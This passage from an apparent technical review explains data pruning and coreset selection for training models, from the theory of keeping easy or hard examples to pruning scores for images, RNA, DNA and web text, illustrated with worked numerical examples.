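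The *EvoLM* experiments also used replay when moving from general web text to mathematics. Training on 50 billion tokens of mathematics gave a score of 19.3% on a test of school mathematics problems. Replacing 8 billion of those tokens with general text raised the score to 21.0%, but replacing 1.6 billion lowered it from 19.3% to about 16%, and replacing 16 billion lowered it to about 15%. Because the pattern is irregular and comes from single runs, it is weak evidence for any particular share of general text.

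A developer who controls pretraining and knows the target task can mix some of that task's data into pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests this in models of 135 million parameters that were pretrained, post-trained on a target dataset and then fine-tuned on something else. In all four training pipelines tested, mixing in the post-training data improved the trade-off between retaining earlier learning and performing well on the last task. The models retained more from both earlier stages and could also reach a lower loss on the last task.

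*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to a 1-billion-parameter model's 50 billion pretraining tokens substantially improved the results of later reinforcement learning on difficult math problems. The addition also made pretraining a fifth longer, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training rather than from the better match between the pretraining data and the problems.

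Early mixing is harder when there is little target data. If a dataset of 50 million tokens makes up 5% of a 100-billion-token run, the model sees it 100 times, and repeating a small part of the data that often can considerably harm the model. The developer can use a smaller share or collect more text from the same field. Mixing also has to begin before pretraining ends, so it helps little with a general model whose later tasks are still unknown.

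## Whether to keep easy or hard examples: the theory of pruning

Even in a dataset without duplicates, some examples teach a model more than others. A developer can rank examples by difficulty, using scores from a partly trained model, and train on only the easiest or the hardest. Early work on image classifiers kept the hardest. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) used a mathematical model simple enough to solve, and found that whether to keep easy or hard examples depends on how much data there is.

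### A teacher, a probe and a student

The model describes a task with two possible labels and has four steps:

1. A teacher labels P random inputs. Each input x is a list of N numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the teacher is a list of N weights, T. The label y is +1 if the weighted sum T·x is positive and −1 if it is negative. The inputs for which the sum is zero form the boundary, which is a straight line when N is 2.
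2. A probe, which is another linear classifier, trains briefly on these examples. Its weights, J, give each example a margin.
3. The experimenter keeps a fraction f of the examples, such as those with the smallest margins.
4. A new student trains to completion on the kept examples alone. Its test error is the share of new inputs that it labels differently from the teacher.

The margin is m = y × (J·x), which is negative if the probe misclassifies the example. If J has length 1, the size of the margin is the example's distance from the probe's boundary. An example with a small margin is hard because a slight turn of the boundary would change its predicted label. Almost any reasonable classifier predicts the same label for an example far from the boundary, so that example adds little information beyond the other examples.

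Suppose the true boundary is a vertical line through the origin, with positive examples on its right. The table gives the margins of five points, measured first from the true boundary and then from a probe's boundary, which is 20 degrees off.

| Point | Label | True margin | Probe's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2.0, 0.5) | +1 | 2.0 | 2.05 |
| B (−1.5, 1.0) | −1 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| C (0.1, 0.2) | +1 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
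| D (−0.3, −0.5) | −1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| E (0.6, −1.6) | +1 | 0.6 | 0.02 |

A and B are easy by either measure. C and D are actually the two hardest points, but an experimenter relying on this probe would keep C and E. E is twice as far from the true boundary as D.

### Why scarce data favours easy examples

Sorscher and colleagues first assumed a perfect probe. With few examples per weight, keeping the hardest examples gave a higher error than keeping the same number at random, and keeping the easiest was better. With many examples per weight, keeping the hardest was better.

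A cruder student helps explain the first half of this result. It adds up the positive inputs, subtracts the negative ones, and uses the total as its weights. Each example moves the total by its margin in the teacher's direction and randomly in the other N − 1 directions. If there are as many kept examples as weights, the tangent of the angle between student and teacher is about 1 divided by the average margin. The test error is this angle divided by 180 degrees.

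| Kept examples | Average margin | Angle to teacher | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.80 | 51° | 29% |
| Hardest half of a pool | 0.32 | 72° | 40% |
| Easiest half of a pool | 1.27 | 38° | 21% |

Hard examples contain almost as much random variation as easy ones but much less signal. This student would always do better with easy examples, because it never uses the exact position of the boundary. A better student gets the rough direction right once it has enough data, and then only examples near the boundary can correct the remaining error.

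The switch also appeared in an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10. Sorscher and colleagues think earlier researchers missed it because they started from large datasets.

### Information near the boundary

With random examples, the student's error eventually falls in proportion to N/P, so halving it takes twice as much data. A one-dimensional version of the task shows why. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and those above an unknown threshold are positive. After 98 random examples, the interval that could still contain the threshold has an average length of 0.02. About 98% of further random examples fall outside it, so their labels are already known. Shortening the interval to 0.002 takes 998 random examples in total, but only nine if each example is the midpoint of the remaining interval.

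Keeping a fixed share of the hardest examples reduces the error faster at first but doesn't change the power law. If the kept examples are the nearest tenth of the pool, they come from a band of width 0.1 around the threshold, and 98 of them narrow the interval to about 0.002. But they are still random within that band, so halving the interval again takes twice as many. Sorscher and colleagues found the same in their model, where for any fixed share f, the error first fell exponentially with the number of kept examples and then returned to the ordinary power law.

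To avoid this, the experimenter has to keep a smaller share f of the pool as it grows, so that the band of kept examples narrows as the student's uncertainty shrinks. With the best f for each size of kept set, the error fell at least exponentially as the kept set grew.

Sorscher and colleagues also measured how much each additional example reduces the entropy of the possible teachers, which is the uncertainty about which weights produced the labels. For random examples, this information gain shrinks towards zero. With increasingly aggressive pruning, it approaches 1 nat (the unit of information based on natural logarithms) per example. A label with two possible values can carry at most 0.69 nats, so some of this information must come from the selection itself. An example that survives aggressive pruning by a perfect probe is almost certainly close to the boundary, which is informative even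 without its label. Sorscher and colleagues give a similar reason why the error can fall faster than exponentially.

The exponential result applies to the size of the kept set, and the pool it is drawn from still has to be large. In the one-dimensional task, no selection from 98 random examples can narrow the interval further than all 98 do, so pruning saves training compute but doesn't reduce the amount of data that must be collected.

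### How an imperfect score limits pruning

A real probe is never perfectly aligned with the teacher, so the examples nearest to the probe's boundary include some that are far from the true boundary, like point E. Sorscher and colleagues calculated that with a large pool and a probe 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24% of the data brings no further improvement. For a probe 20 degrees off, the limit is 46%. These probes would look fairly good in ordinary use, as they misclassify only 5.6% and 11.1% of new inputs.

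The geometry helps to explain these limits. The nearest 24% of examples lie within 0.31 of the probe's boundary, and when the probe is 10 degrees off, that band contains about 92% of the points on the teacher's boundary. The nearest 46% lie within 0.61, and when the probe is 20 degrees off, that wider band contains about 93%. Pruning harder would remove examples where the two boundaries are farthest apart, which is also where the student could correct the probe's error.

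Sorscher and colleagues tested pruning on photographs of house numbers, using scores from a probe trained for either 4 or 40 epochs. With the 4-epoch scores, error could not fall faster than a power law, but the 40-epoch scores showed no such limit. Exponential improvement therefore depends on a very good score, which takes more compute to produce.

The theory also ignores the labels needed to train the probe. Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, analysed a case where a developer can label only part of a pool and must use some of those labels to train the probe. The best split lies in between, because a probe trained on too few labels selects badly, while training it on too many leaves few labels for the examples it selects. They found this trade-off both in theory and in chest X-ray data.

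Having to train the probe can reverse the advice for scarce data. With as many unlabelled inputs as weights, keeping easy examples beat keeping hard ones when the exact margins were already known. When the probe had to learn from the same small budget, keeping easy examples was consistently worse, probably because they reinforced the probe's mistakes. In another case with more data, a mixture of very easy and very hard examples worked better than either kind alone.

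### What a score leaves out

A pruning score can also fail by removing whole kinds of examples. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) considers methods that score each example separately and keep those on one side of a cut-off. However large the pool, the kept set contains nothing from the other side. A model trained on it therefore learns the best classifier for the kept region, which may not be the best one for all the data.

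Noisy labels make this worse. Suppose 90% of the examples at some input are positive, and a well-trained classifier gives a 0.9 probability of a positive label. A common difficulty score is the distance between the label and this probability, which is 0.1 for the positive examples and 0.9 for the negative ones. An example exactly on the boundary scores 0.5, so the "hardest" examples are the ones with unlikely labels. When Ayed and Hayou kept the hardest 20% in a simulation of this kind, the labels on the two sides of the boundary were swapped compared with the full dataset.

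They proved that on two-label tasks with noisy labels, if the model is flexible enough and the kept share of the data is small enough, pruning by any such label-based score leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Random selection does not have this problem. In their tests on small photographs, three published scores generally did worse than random selection when they kept less than about 30% of the data. A score that ignores labels avoids the reversal, but then nothing constrains the model in regions without examples.

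The two theories are compatible. In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, the teacher labels every example correctly. Its boundary is flat, so a student that has learned where the boundary lies can label inputs at any distance from it. In Ayed and Hayou's own tests with a small neural network, pruning beat the power law on noise-free data with a flat boundary, but did poorly on non-linear and noisy data when only a small share of the data was kept.

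To fix this, they propose filling part of the kept set with random examples from the discarded region and giving these more weight in training. If a developer keeps 20% of the pool and picks a tenth of that at random, each random example needs 41 times the normal weight to represent the region fairly. In the simulation, this method needed a third to a half as much data as random selection to reach the same error. But random selection was still better when only 10% of the pool was kept, because a few heavily weighted examples add a lot of noise even though they restore the right average.

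### How a subset can beat the full dataset

Pruning can improve the student as well as save compute if the full dataset contains examples that make the student worse. *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) shows when this is possible. In the paper's setting, the examples start without labels. A surrogate model, which serves as the probe, predicts the labels, and the developer uses its predictions to choose which examples to label and train on.

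When there are many examples per parameter and a standard statistical model correctly describes how the labels arise, no subset can beat the full sample, because each example adds a non-negative amount of information. Removing examples can help if the model is wrong about the data. Suppose a learner averages 100 measurements with independent noise, weighting them equally, when ninety have a noise variance of 1 and ten have a variance of 16. Dropping the ten noisier measurements reduces the variance of the average from 0.025 to about 0.011.

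| Method | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Average all 100 | 0.0250 |
| Drop the ten noisy measurements | 0.0111 |
| Use all 100, weighted by 1/variance | 0.0110 |

Dropping a tenth of the data more than halves the variance, because the plain average wrongly treats all measurements as equally reliable. If the average weights each measurement by its reliability, keeping the noisy ones helps slightly. Kolossov and colleagues proved that both linear and logistic regression can have lower error when trained on a selected subset than when trained on all the data, if the model does not fit the data. They also found this in an image classification task with about 34,000 training images. The surrogate model used to select examples worked about as well when trained on 1,472 separate images as when trained on 14,720.

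A weaker surrogate can be good enough partly because it is risky to rely on confident predictions. In the paper's simplest example, inputs fall into groups, and the best number of labels to collect for a group is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a positive label. If the surrogate estimates p at 0.45 for one group and 0.01 for another, the first should get five times as many labels. But if each estimate could be wrong by 0.05, the safest choice is to assume 0.50 and 0.06, which lowers the ratio to about two.

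Kolossov and colleagues also found that using weights to correct for how examples were selected, as Ayed and Hayou recommend, can be very inefficient. In one regression example, the weighted method had more than 30 times the error of a method that kept the most informative inputs without weights. That example assumes the linear model is correct, so the choice of inputs doesn't bias the answer. If the model is wrong, leaving out the weights can give the student the wrong answer however much data it has.

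In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) also allowed for labels from an imperfect source. They compared four cases, combining little or plenty of data with good or poor labels. Keeping just the hard examples beat keeping everything only when data was plentiful and the labels were good.

Even with perfect labels, a subset can beat the full dataset because here too the learner is poorly suited to the task. It fits the labels +1 and −1 by minimising squared error, so it penalises very confident correct answers. With plenty of data, a positive example three units from the boundary gets an output of about 2.4, and training pulls that output back towards 1. The easy examples therefore act as noise. With 100 examples per weight, the full dataset gives a test error of about 2.4%, and the hardest fifth, chosen with exact margins, gives about 0.6%.

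Dohmatob and colleagues proved that keeping easy examples is best when the labels are poor, the pruning score is accurate, data is plentiful and the kept share is fixed. If the labels come from a classifier whose boundary is 20 degrees off, 11% of them are wrong, and the errors cluster near the true boundary, where the hardest examples are. About 43% of labels are wrong among the hardest tenth, compared with 0.5% among the easiest half. In an ImageNet experiment with labels from another model, keeping easy images worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

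Several of these analyses assume that examples are scored by a perfect or separately trained probe, which could bring in outside information. Cui and Lu instead trained the probe on the full dataset they then pruned. A student trained on the remaining data could still beat one trained on all of it. In one case, they kept only examples far from the probe's decision boundary. In the other, they flipped 20% of the labels at random and discarded every example the probe misclassified.

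The classes in the noisy example overlap so much that even the best classifier would discard about a third of the data, and only about half of the discarded labels would be wrong. But the share of wrong labels among the kept examples would fall from 20% to about 6%, which can be worth the loss of data.

Cui and Lu point out that these demonstrations, like earlier ones, use fixed regularization. Tuning the regularization removed the error peak described in the section on double descent, and it might also remove some of the advantage of pruning.

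### What does not carry over to text

The margin has no direct equivalent in language modelling. Kolossov and colleagues note that distance from the boundary measures uncertainty only in fairly special cases with two labels. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, several of which are often reasonable. The usual substitute is the loss, but a high loss can come from informative text, which the model could learn to predict with more training, or from text that is inherently unpredictable, like a list of random serial numbers. Scoring text by loss therefore risks the same mistake as keeping the examples with unlikely labels.

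A language model also has to learn probabilities, so it can tolerate much less distortion of the proportions in its training data than a classifier that only has to pick the more likely answer. Suppose 90% of the sentences about Australia's capital name Canberra and 10% name Sydney. If a developer removes easy sentences until the two cities are equally common, the model will learn to give each a probability of 50%. Its average loss on that word in the original text will be 0.69, compared with 0.33 if it had learned the true proportions.

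The predicted exponential improvement depends on every example providing information about the same boundary. A text corpus covers many separate facts and patterns, so a hard sentence about chemistry teaches a model little about Finnish grammar. Documents also mix easy and hard tokens, which a document-level score averages together. The 24% and 46% limits can't be applied to text either, because there is no known teacher from which to measure a probe's angle. Developers can't tell from a ratio such as 20 tokens per parameter whether data is scarce in the theory's sense.

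Dohmatob and colleagues apply their theory to language models that solve mathematics problems, but the evidence is weak. They cite a model that scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after fine-tuning on 1,000 selected problems, compared with 53.3% after fine-tuning on the full set of 59,000. The competition has 30 questions, so the scores differ by one question. On the hardest AIME questions, by contrast, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million, though the two sets of examples came from different collections.

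Dohmatob and colleagues explain the contrast by treating the base model as a source of labels that is good on average but poor on hard questions. But they mention elsewhere in the paper that a stronger model wrote the solutions in these datasets. The results also concern fine-tuning, and they leave tests of their theory on text to future work. Pruning a pretraining corpus by difficulty therefore needs its own evidence, such as the experiments with perplexity scores in a later section.

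## Pruning scores and coresets for images and biological data

The theory measures an example's difficulty by its distance from a linear boundary, but deep networks don't have a linear boundary. Researchers have devised other measures for real datasets, mostly using image classifiers, where labels show which examples a network gets wrong. Some methods give each example a pruning score. Others choose a coreset, a small subset that should give roughly the same training results as the full dataset.

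### Scoring each example

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) checked whether a network labelled an image correctly each time the image came up in training. An image's forgetting count rose by one whenever the network got it wrong after getting it right the previous time. Images the network never learned ranked as the most forgotten. The researchers then removed the least forgotten images and trained a new network on the rest.

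Across five runs on CIFAR-10, the network never forgot 31% of the images once it had learned them. Removing the 30% of training images with the lowest forgetting counts left test accuracy about the same, and removing 35% lowered it by less than 0.2 percentage points. When Toneva and colleagues gave a fifth of the images random labels, the network forgot those images most often. A high count can therefore indicate either an informative image or a wrong label.

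The ranking by forgetting counts took about 75 of 200 epochs to become stable. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for a score that works earlier. Their EL2N score is the length of the network's error vector:

EL2N = √((p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + …)

Here p₁ is the probability that the network gives to class 1, and y₁ is 1 if class 1 is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are three classes and an image belongs to class 1. A network that gives the classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 makes errors of −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for a score of 0.37. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 1.21. Paul and colleagues averaged the scores of ten separately trained networks, because scores from a single network worked less well.

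EL2N approximates the length of an example's gradient, which limits how much removing the example can change a training step. Paul and colleagues used scores from early in training to remove half of CIFAR-10, or a quarter of a similar dataset with 100 classes, without losing accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when they pruned much more. At that level, discarding the highest-scoring images as well worked better, even when nobody had added wrong labels.

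The original version of the paper also reported that gradient lengths could identify useful images before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, reproduced the main results but not this one, which came from a software bug. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the error.

An image's memorization score is the probability that a network labels it correctly after training on it, minus the probability after training without it. Retraining without each image would take far too long, so *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet. About 1,400 of them trained on any given image and about 600 did not. If 95% of the first group and 40% of the second label the image correctly, its score is 0.55. About 32% of the images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4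 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

Forgetting counts, EL2N and memorization scores all need a label for every image, but Sorscher and colleagues proposed a score that needs none. They embedded the images with a network trained without labels, grouped the embeddings with k-means, and measured the cosine distance from each image to its nearest cluster centre. Images far from every centre count as hard. The last step of D4, which removes typical web documents, works in much the same way.

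### Choosing the subset as a whole

Scoring examples separately can leave a developer with many similar hard images and no images of some other kind. In k-center selection, the kept examples, called centres, must cover the whole dataset. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, choose a fixed number of centres to minimize the largest distance between any example and its nearest centre. Finding the best set is slow, but a simple greedy algorithm comes close. It starts with one example and repeatedly adds the example farthest from its nearest centre.

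Suppose five examples have embeddings at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, and the algorithm starts with A. The table shows the distance from each example to its nearest centre.

| Example | Position | Centre A | Centres A and E | Centres A, E and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest distance | | 10 | 2 | 1 |

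The algorithm first adds E, which is farthest from A, and then C. With only A and E as centres, the largest distance from any example to its nearest centre is 2, whereas B and D would have given 1. The greedy result is never more than twice the best possible distance, so this is the worst case. A sixth example at 100 would become the second centre, even if it were a corrupted file. Sener and Savarese therefore also describe a version that may leave a limited number of outliers uncovered.

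Gradient matching chooses a subset that would change the model in the same way as the full dataset. Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019) introduced one such method, CRAIG, in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*. It selects examples to minimise the total distance from each example's gradient to the nearest selected one, and weights each selected example by the number of examples it represents.

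If the five positions above are the gradients of a model with one parameter, a greedy search picks C first and then D (or E, which is equally good). C represents A, B and itself, and D represents E and itself. The weighted sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × 9 = 24, close to the true sum of 22.

Mirzasoleiman and colleagues report training up to six times faster on convex problems, whose loss has a single valley, and up to three times faster on non-convex ones, with practically the same test error. But gradients change as a network learns, so a subset chosen early in training may soon match them poorly. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025) add in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* that matching the training gradient improves performance on new examples only indirectly.

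| Method | Needs labels | Cost of scoring or selection |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting counts | Yes | Up to one full training run |
| EL2N | Yes | Ten runs of about 20 epochs |
| Memorization | Yes | 2,000 runs on 70% of the data (for ImageNet) |
| Distance to a cluster centre | No | An embedding for every example, then k-means |
| k-center | No | An embedding for every example, then its distance to every centre |
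| CRAIG | Yes, for a classifier | Gradients for every example, recalculated as the model changes |

### The ImageNet comparison and the cost of scoring

Researchers had developed most of these scores on small datasets. In 2022, Sorscher and colleagues compared ten of them, including forgetting counts, EL2N, memorization and two versions of the distance to a cluster centre, on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Most beat random selection, but only a few allowed a substantial share of the images to be removed without losing accuracy. The best needed about 80% of the images to match the accuracy of training on all of them. Memorization was the strongest of the older scores, and the label-free version of the cluster distance did at least as well when at least 70–80% of the images were kept.

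All the scores made the classes less balanced, which lowered accuracy. For instance, if most images of one class are easy, keeping the hardest images nearly eliminates that class. Sorscher and colleagues had to partially rebalance the classes to get the results above.

They also found that networks pretrained on ImageNet pruned to half its size, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, did at least as well as networks pretrained on all of ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a harder task might have revealed a drop in performance.

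Newer scores do slightly better. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026) cites Dyn-Unc, which removed 25% of ImageNet with no drop in accuracy, and InfoMax, which removed up to 35%. Nobody had compared the two directly, and the experiments used different networks.

These figures exclude the computation needed for scoring. Wilson and colleagues found that removing 25% of ImageNet saved 24–33% of the energy per epoch, depending on the network. Scoring with Dyn-Unc can take as much computation as a full training run, so it saves computation overall only after three or four runs on the pruned dataset. EL2N scoring on CIFAR-10 uses ten runs of 20 epochs, which together take about as much computation as one run of 200 epochs. Pruning removes half the data, so two runs on the pruned dataset save about as much computation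 as the scoring used.

Memorization scores take far more compute. Training 2,000 networks on 70% of ImageNet uses as much as 1,400 full runs, so removing a fifth of the images would recover that compute only after 7,000 runs. Computing the scores makes no sense for one developer, but sharing them could still be worthwhile, because Wilson and colleagues estimate that researchers trained models on ImageNet about 46,000 times between 2017 and 2025.

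Scoring with a smaller network means that pruning saves time overall after fewer training runs. Toneva and colleagues got forgetting counts from a network that took 2 hours to train, then used them to prune the data for a network that took 8 hours. The larger network performed almost as well with 30% of the images removed. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, pruning saves 2.4 hours per run, which is more than the 2 hours spent on scoring.

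### Random selection at heavy pruning

Random selection takes almost no compute, so another method is worth using only if it performs better. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, compared random selection with forgetting counts and EL2N on CIFAR-10, MNIST's handwritten digits and an artificial dataset. Unlike most earlier researchers, they continued pruning until almost no data was left.

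They could remove roughly 40% of CIFAR-10, 90% of MNIST and 40% of the artificial data with negligible loss. But at these levels, accuracy was only about 2 percentage points higher with the scores than with random selection on CIFAR-10, and the difference was smaller on the other two datasets. With very small subsets, random selection did better than both scores on all three datasets.

Keeping the easiest examples instead of the hardest improved the results for very small subsets, as the theory of easy and hard examples predicts for scarce data. Random selection was still better, which suggests that a very small dataset needs a mixture of easy and hard examples. Freese and Theunissen explain that an example's value depends on which other examples are kept. An ordinary picture of a cat adds little to a dataset with thousands of similar ones, but becomes important once the others are removed.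 Scores computed on the full dataset don't take this into account.

Wrong labels did even more damage to the rankings. When Freese and Theunissen mislabelled 30% of the training examples, keeping the highest-scoring ones worked very badly, because these included most of the errors. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the examples with the highest EL2N scores first instead worked almost as well as knowing which labels were wrong. The datasets were small and the errors were assigned at random, and real errors may be harder to separate from unusual but correct examples.

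### Influence scores for RNA and proteins

Biological sequences used in pretraining have no labels, but the gradients of the pretraining task can supply a score. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Data Pruning for Pretraining Biological Foundation Models at Scale*, started with RNA-FM, a model pretrained on 23 million RNA sequences. They briefly trained it further on a random sample of 200,000 and then gave each sequence the score

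influence = g₁²/F₁ + g₂²/F₂ + …

Here g₁ is the sequence's gradient for the model's first parameter, and F₁ is that parameter's squared gradient, averaged over the sample. A high score means the sequence would change the model unusually strongly.

Wu and colleagues selected 200,000 sequences in two ways, by taking the highest scores and by sampling from the whole range of scores. They trained new models from scratch on each selection for ten epochs and compared them with a model trained on 200,000 random sequences and with the original RNA-FM:

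| Test (higher is better) | All 23 million | Random | Highest scores | Whole range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of RNA, accuracy | 91.9 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| Chemical modifications, area under the curve | 95.0 | 91.9 | 93.2 | 93.9 |
| CRISPR effectiveness, rank correlation | 31.9 | 26.7 | 27.1 | 32.9 |
| Secondary structure, F1 score | 62.2 | 55.6 | 57.1 | 56.4 |
| Contacts within the molecule, precision | 93.9 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.2 |

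The selected sequences usually gave better results than random ones, but the full dataset was generally much better. An untrained network scored 79.5% on RNA types, so the best selection recovered only about a quarter of the benefit of full pretraining.

The two results in which a selected subset appears to beat the full dataset are unconvincing. On the CRISPR gene-editing test, sampling the whole range gave a better rank correlation than RNA-FM but a larger squared error (0.0135 against 0.0118). On the contact test, random sequences also beat the full dataset, so the influence score cannot explain the improvement.

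Wu and colleagues also chose 200,000 of about 4.5 million protein sequences. Sampling the whole range gave 79.3% accuracy at predicting where a protein is located, compared with 73.6% for randomly chosen sequences. ESM-C, a published protein model trained on 2.78 billion sequences, scored 91.6%.

For both RNA and proteins, pretraining on the 200,000 selected sequences also gave better results than pretraining on 2 million random ones, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that the data are considerably redundant. This shows that the choice of sequences matters, but it doesn't show that the rest can be discarded. Accuracy on RNA types rose from 82.2% with 2 million random sequences to 91.9% with all 23 million, although the two models may also have differed in how long they were trained.

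The scores come from a model that has already trained on the full dataset, so they don't reduce the compute needed for the first pretraining run. Pretraining RNA-FM took 30 days on eight processors. A developer could save compute only by reusing the selection to train later models, and those would probably perform worse than the original model.

### Dropping DNA that the model already predicts

*Pruning DNA Sequence* (Satter, Islam and Islam, 2026) avoids this extra computation by pruning during pretraining. After every epoch, the method permanently drops each sequence in which the model correctly predicted more than a chosen share of the hidden or upcoming tokens. Because it uses predictions the model already makes during training, it needs no reference model and no extra pass through the data.

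They trained DNABERT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, on their largest dataset, 32.4 million sequences from many species, for up to 47 epochs. They then fine-tuned it on two sets of tasks, GUE and NT-18, where a score of 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. "Processing saved" is the reduction in the number of sequences processed, counting repeats.

| Sequences removed | Processing saved | GPU hours | GUE | NT-18 |
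|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,012 | 71.6 | 69.8 |
| Accuracy of 50% or more | 32% | 713 | 71.5 | 69.0 |
| Accuracy of 20% or more | 77% | 226 | 70.5 | 69.1 |
| Random | 77% | 215 | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| Accuracy of 0% | 55% | 378 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
| All (no pretraining) | 100% | 0 | 60.6 | 47.1 |

With the 20% threshold, the model kept at least 90% of the benefit of pretraining on both sets of tasks and used less than a quarter of the GPU hours. The two control experiments support removing easy sequences. Removing sequences at random gave clearly worse results for the same saving, and removing the hardest ones did about as badly while saving less.

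The random control is not quite a fair comparison, because Satter and colleagues removed the random sequences before training began, whereas their own method let the model see every sequence at least once. When they ranked sequences by accuracy and saved 50% of the processing on four different pruning schedules, GUE scores ranged from 69.7 to 72.0. This 2.3-point range is almost as large as the gap between accuracy-based and random removal, so dropping random sequences gradually would have been a better control.

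The method saved even more with HyenaDNA, a model of 6.6 million parameters trained on human DNA. The 20% threshold saved 96% of the processing and lowered the average score from 77.0 to 76.1, while random removal lowered it to 74.8. But a model without pretraining scored 73.3, so pretraining on the full data added only 3.7 points. On a harder test, finding genes, the method saved 49% of the processing for a version trained on longer sequences and lowered its score from 35.0 to 33.0.

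Pruning sometimes gave better results than the full dataset. The largest gain was 1.2 points on GUE, where a 500-million-parameter model scored 68.2 instead of 67.0 with 10% less processing, though its NT-18 score fell from 74.2 to 74.0. Satter and colleagues note that the gain exceeds the largest standard deviation between repeated runs, 0.6 points. But the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.85, and this was the best of many comparisons. The DNA results are good evidence that pruning can nearly match full pretraining with much less computation, but weak evidence that it can do better.

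The savings also depend on the data. With the same model and the same 20% threshold, pruning saved 77% of the processing on DNA from many species but 46% on human DNA alone. The method can drop a sequence only after the model has trained on it once, so it would save nothing in a single-epoch run, which is how developers often train large language models.

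## Pruning web text for language models

Developers of language models usually prune web text before training starts. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference model. It can be a small language model, a large existing one or a simple classifier.
2. Score every document with it.
3. Decide which part of the score range to keep, such as the middle half.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining text.
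5. Compare it with a model trained on the unpruned pool and with one trained on a random sample as small as the pruned set, using the same number of training tokens for all three.

If the reference model is a language model, it should not have been trained on the documents it scores, because it would then assign them too high a probability.

### Perplexity as a pruning score

Perplexity can rate a text as well as a model. For a text of n tokens, where p₁ is the probability that the reference model gives to the first token, the formula is

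perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

Suppose the text is "Thank you all", and the model gives its three tokens probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. The losses are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the third token were an unusual name with a probability of 1/500, the perplexity would be 20. A typing error with the same probability would also give 20, so a high perplexity can indicate either information or noise.

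Text at either end of the perplexity range can therefore make poor training data. Text with very low perplexity is often boilerplate, such as cookie notices and licence terms, and a new model soon has nothing left to learn from it. Text with very high perplexity is often noise, such as garbled characters. But some useful text also lies near the ends. Computer code, for instance, can have low perplexity because its many brackets and repeated names are easy to predict.

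### Keeping the middle of the range

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested three pruning scores on 7.6 billion tokens from a Common Crawl snapshot that simple rules had already cleaned. They cut the text into sequences of 2,048 tokens and scored each by perplexity, EL2N (the error score from the previous section, averaged over tokens) and memorization. For the memorization score, they gave the reference model 32 tokens and measured what share of the next 32 it reproduced exactly. They then kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the sequences from the bottom, middle or top of each ranking and trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each selection.

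Pruning worked best when it kept text from the middle of the perplexity range, as scored by a 52-billion-parameter model. Keeping the middle 50% improved perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97% compared with the full dataset, and keeping the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%. Keeping the most predictable text gave the worst results. Models trained on data pruned by EL2N or memorization scores never beat the full dataset and did about as well as models trained on random subsets, even though these two scores took far more compute.

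A 0.97% drop in perplexity is a drop of about 0.01 in loss. The scaling law in the first section predicts a drop eight times as large from doubling the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model from 20 to 40 billion tokens. However, repeating the pruned data more often probably hid some of the benefit of better text. Every model trained on 33 billion tokens, or 4.4 epochs on the full dataset, about 9 on half of it and about 14 on 30% of it, so pruning saved no training compute.

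Marion and colleagues repeated the test with 1.5-billion-parameter models, which trained on only 7.6 billion tokens, a single pass over the full dataset. Perplexity pruning improved held-out perplexity by up to 1.5%. But random subsets also beat the full dataset at this model size, and there is no obvious reason why training twice on a random half should beat training once on the whole dataset, so some of the 1.5% is probably noise. The comparison with random subsets is more convincing, because perplexity pruning did better at every subset size they tested.

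The choice of reference model mattered too. The best result with the 52-billion-parameter reference was 2.2% better than the best with a 124-million-parameter one. Among small reference models, one trained on Wikipedia gave slightly better results than one trained on Common Crawl. The reference model didn't need full training, since about 4 billion tokens were enough, though 1 billion were not.

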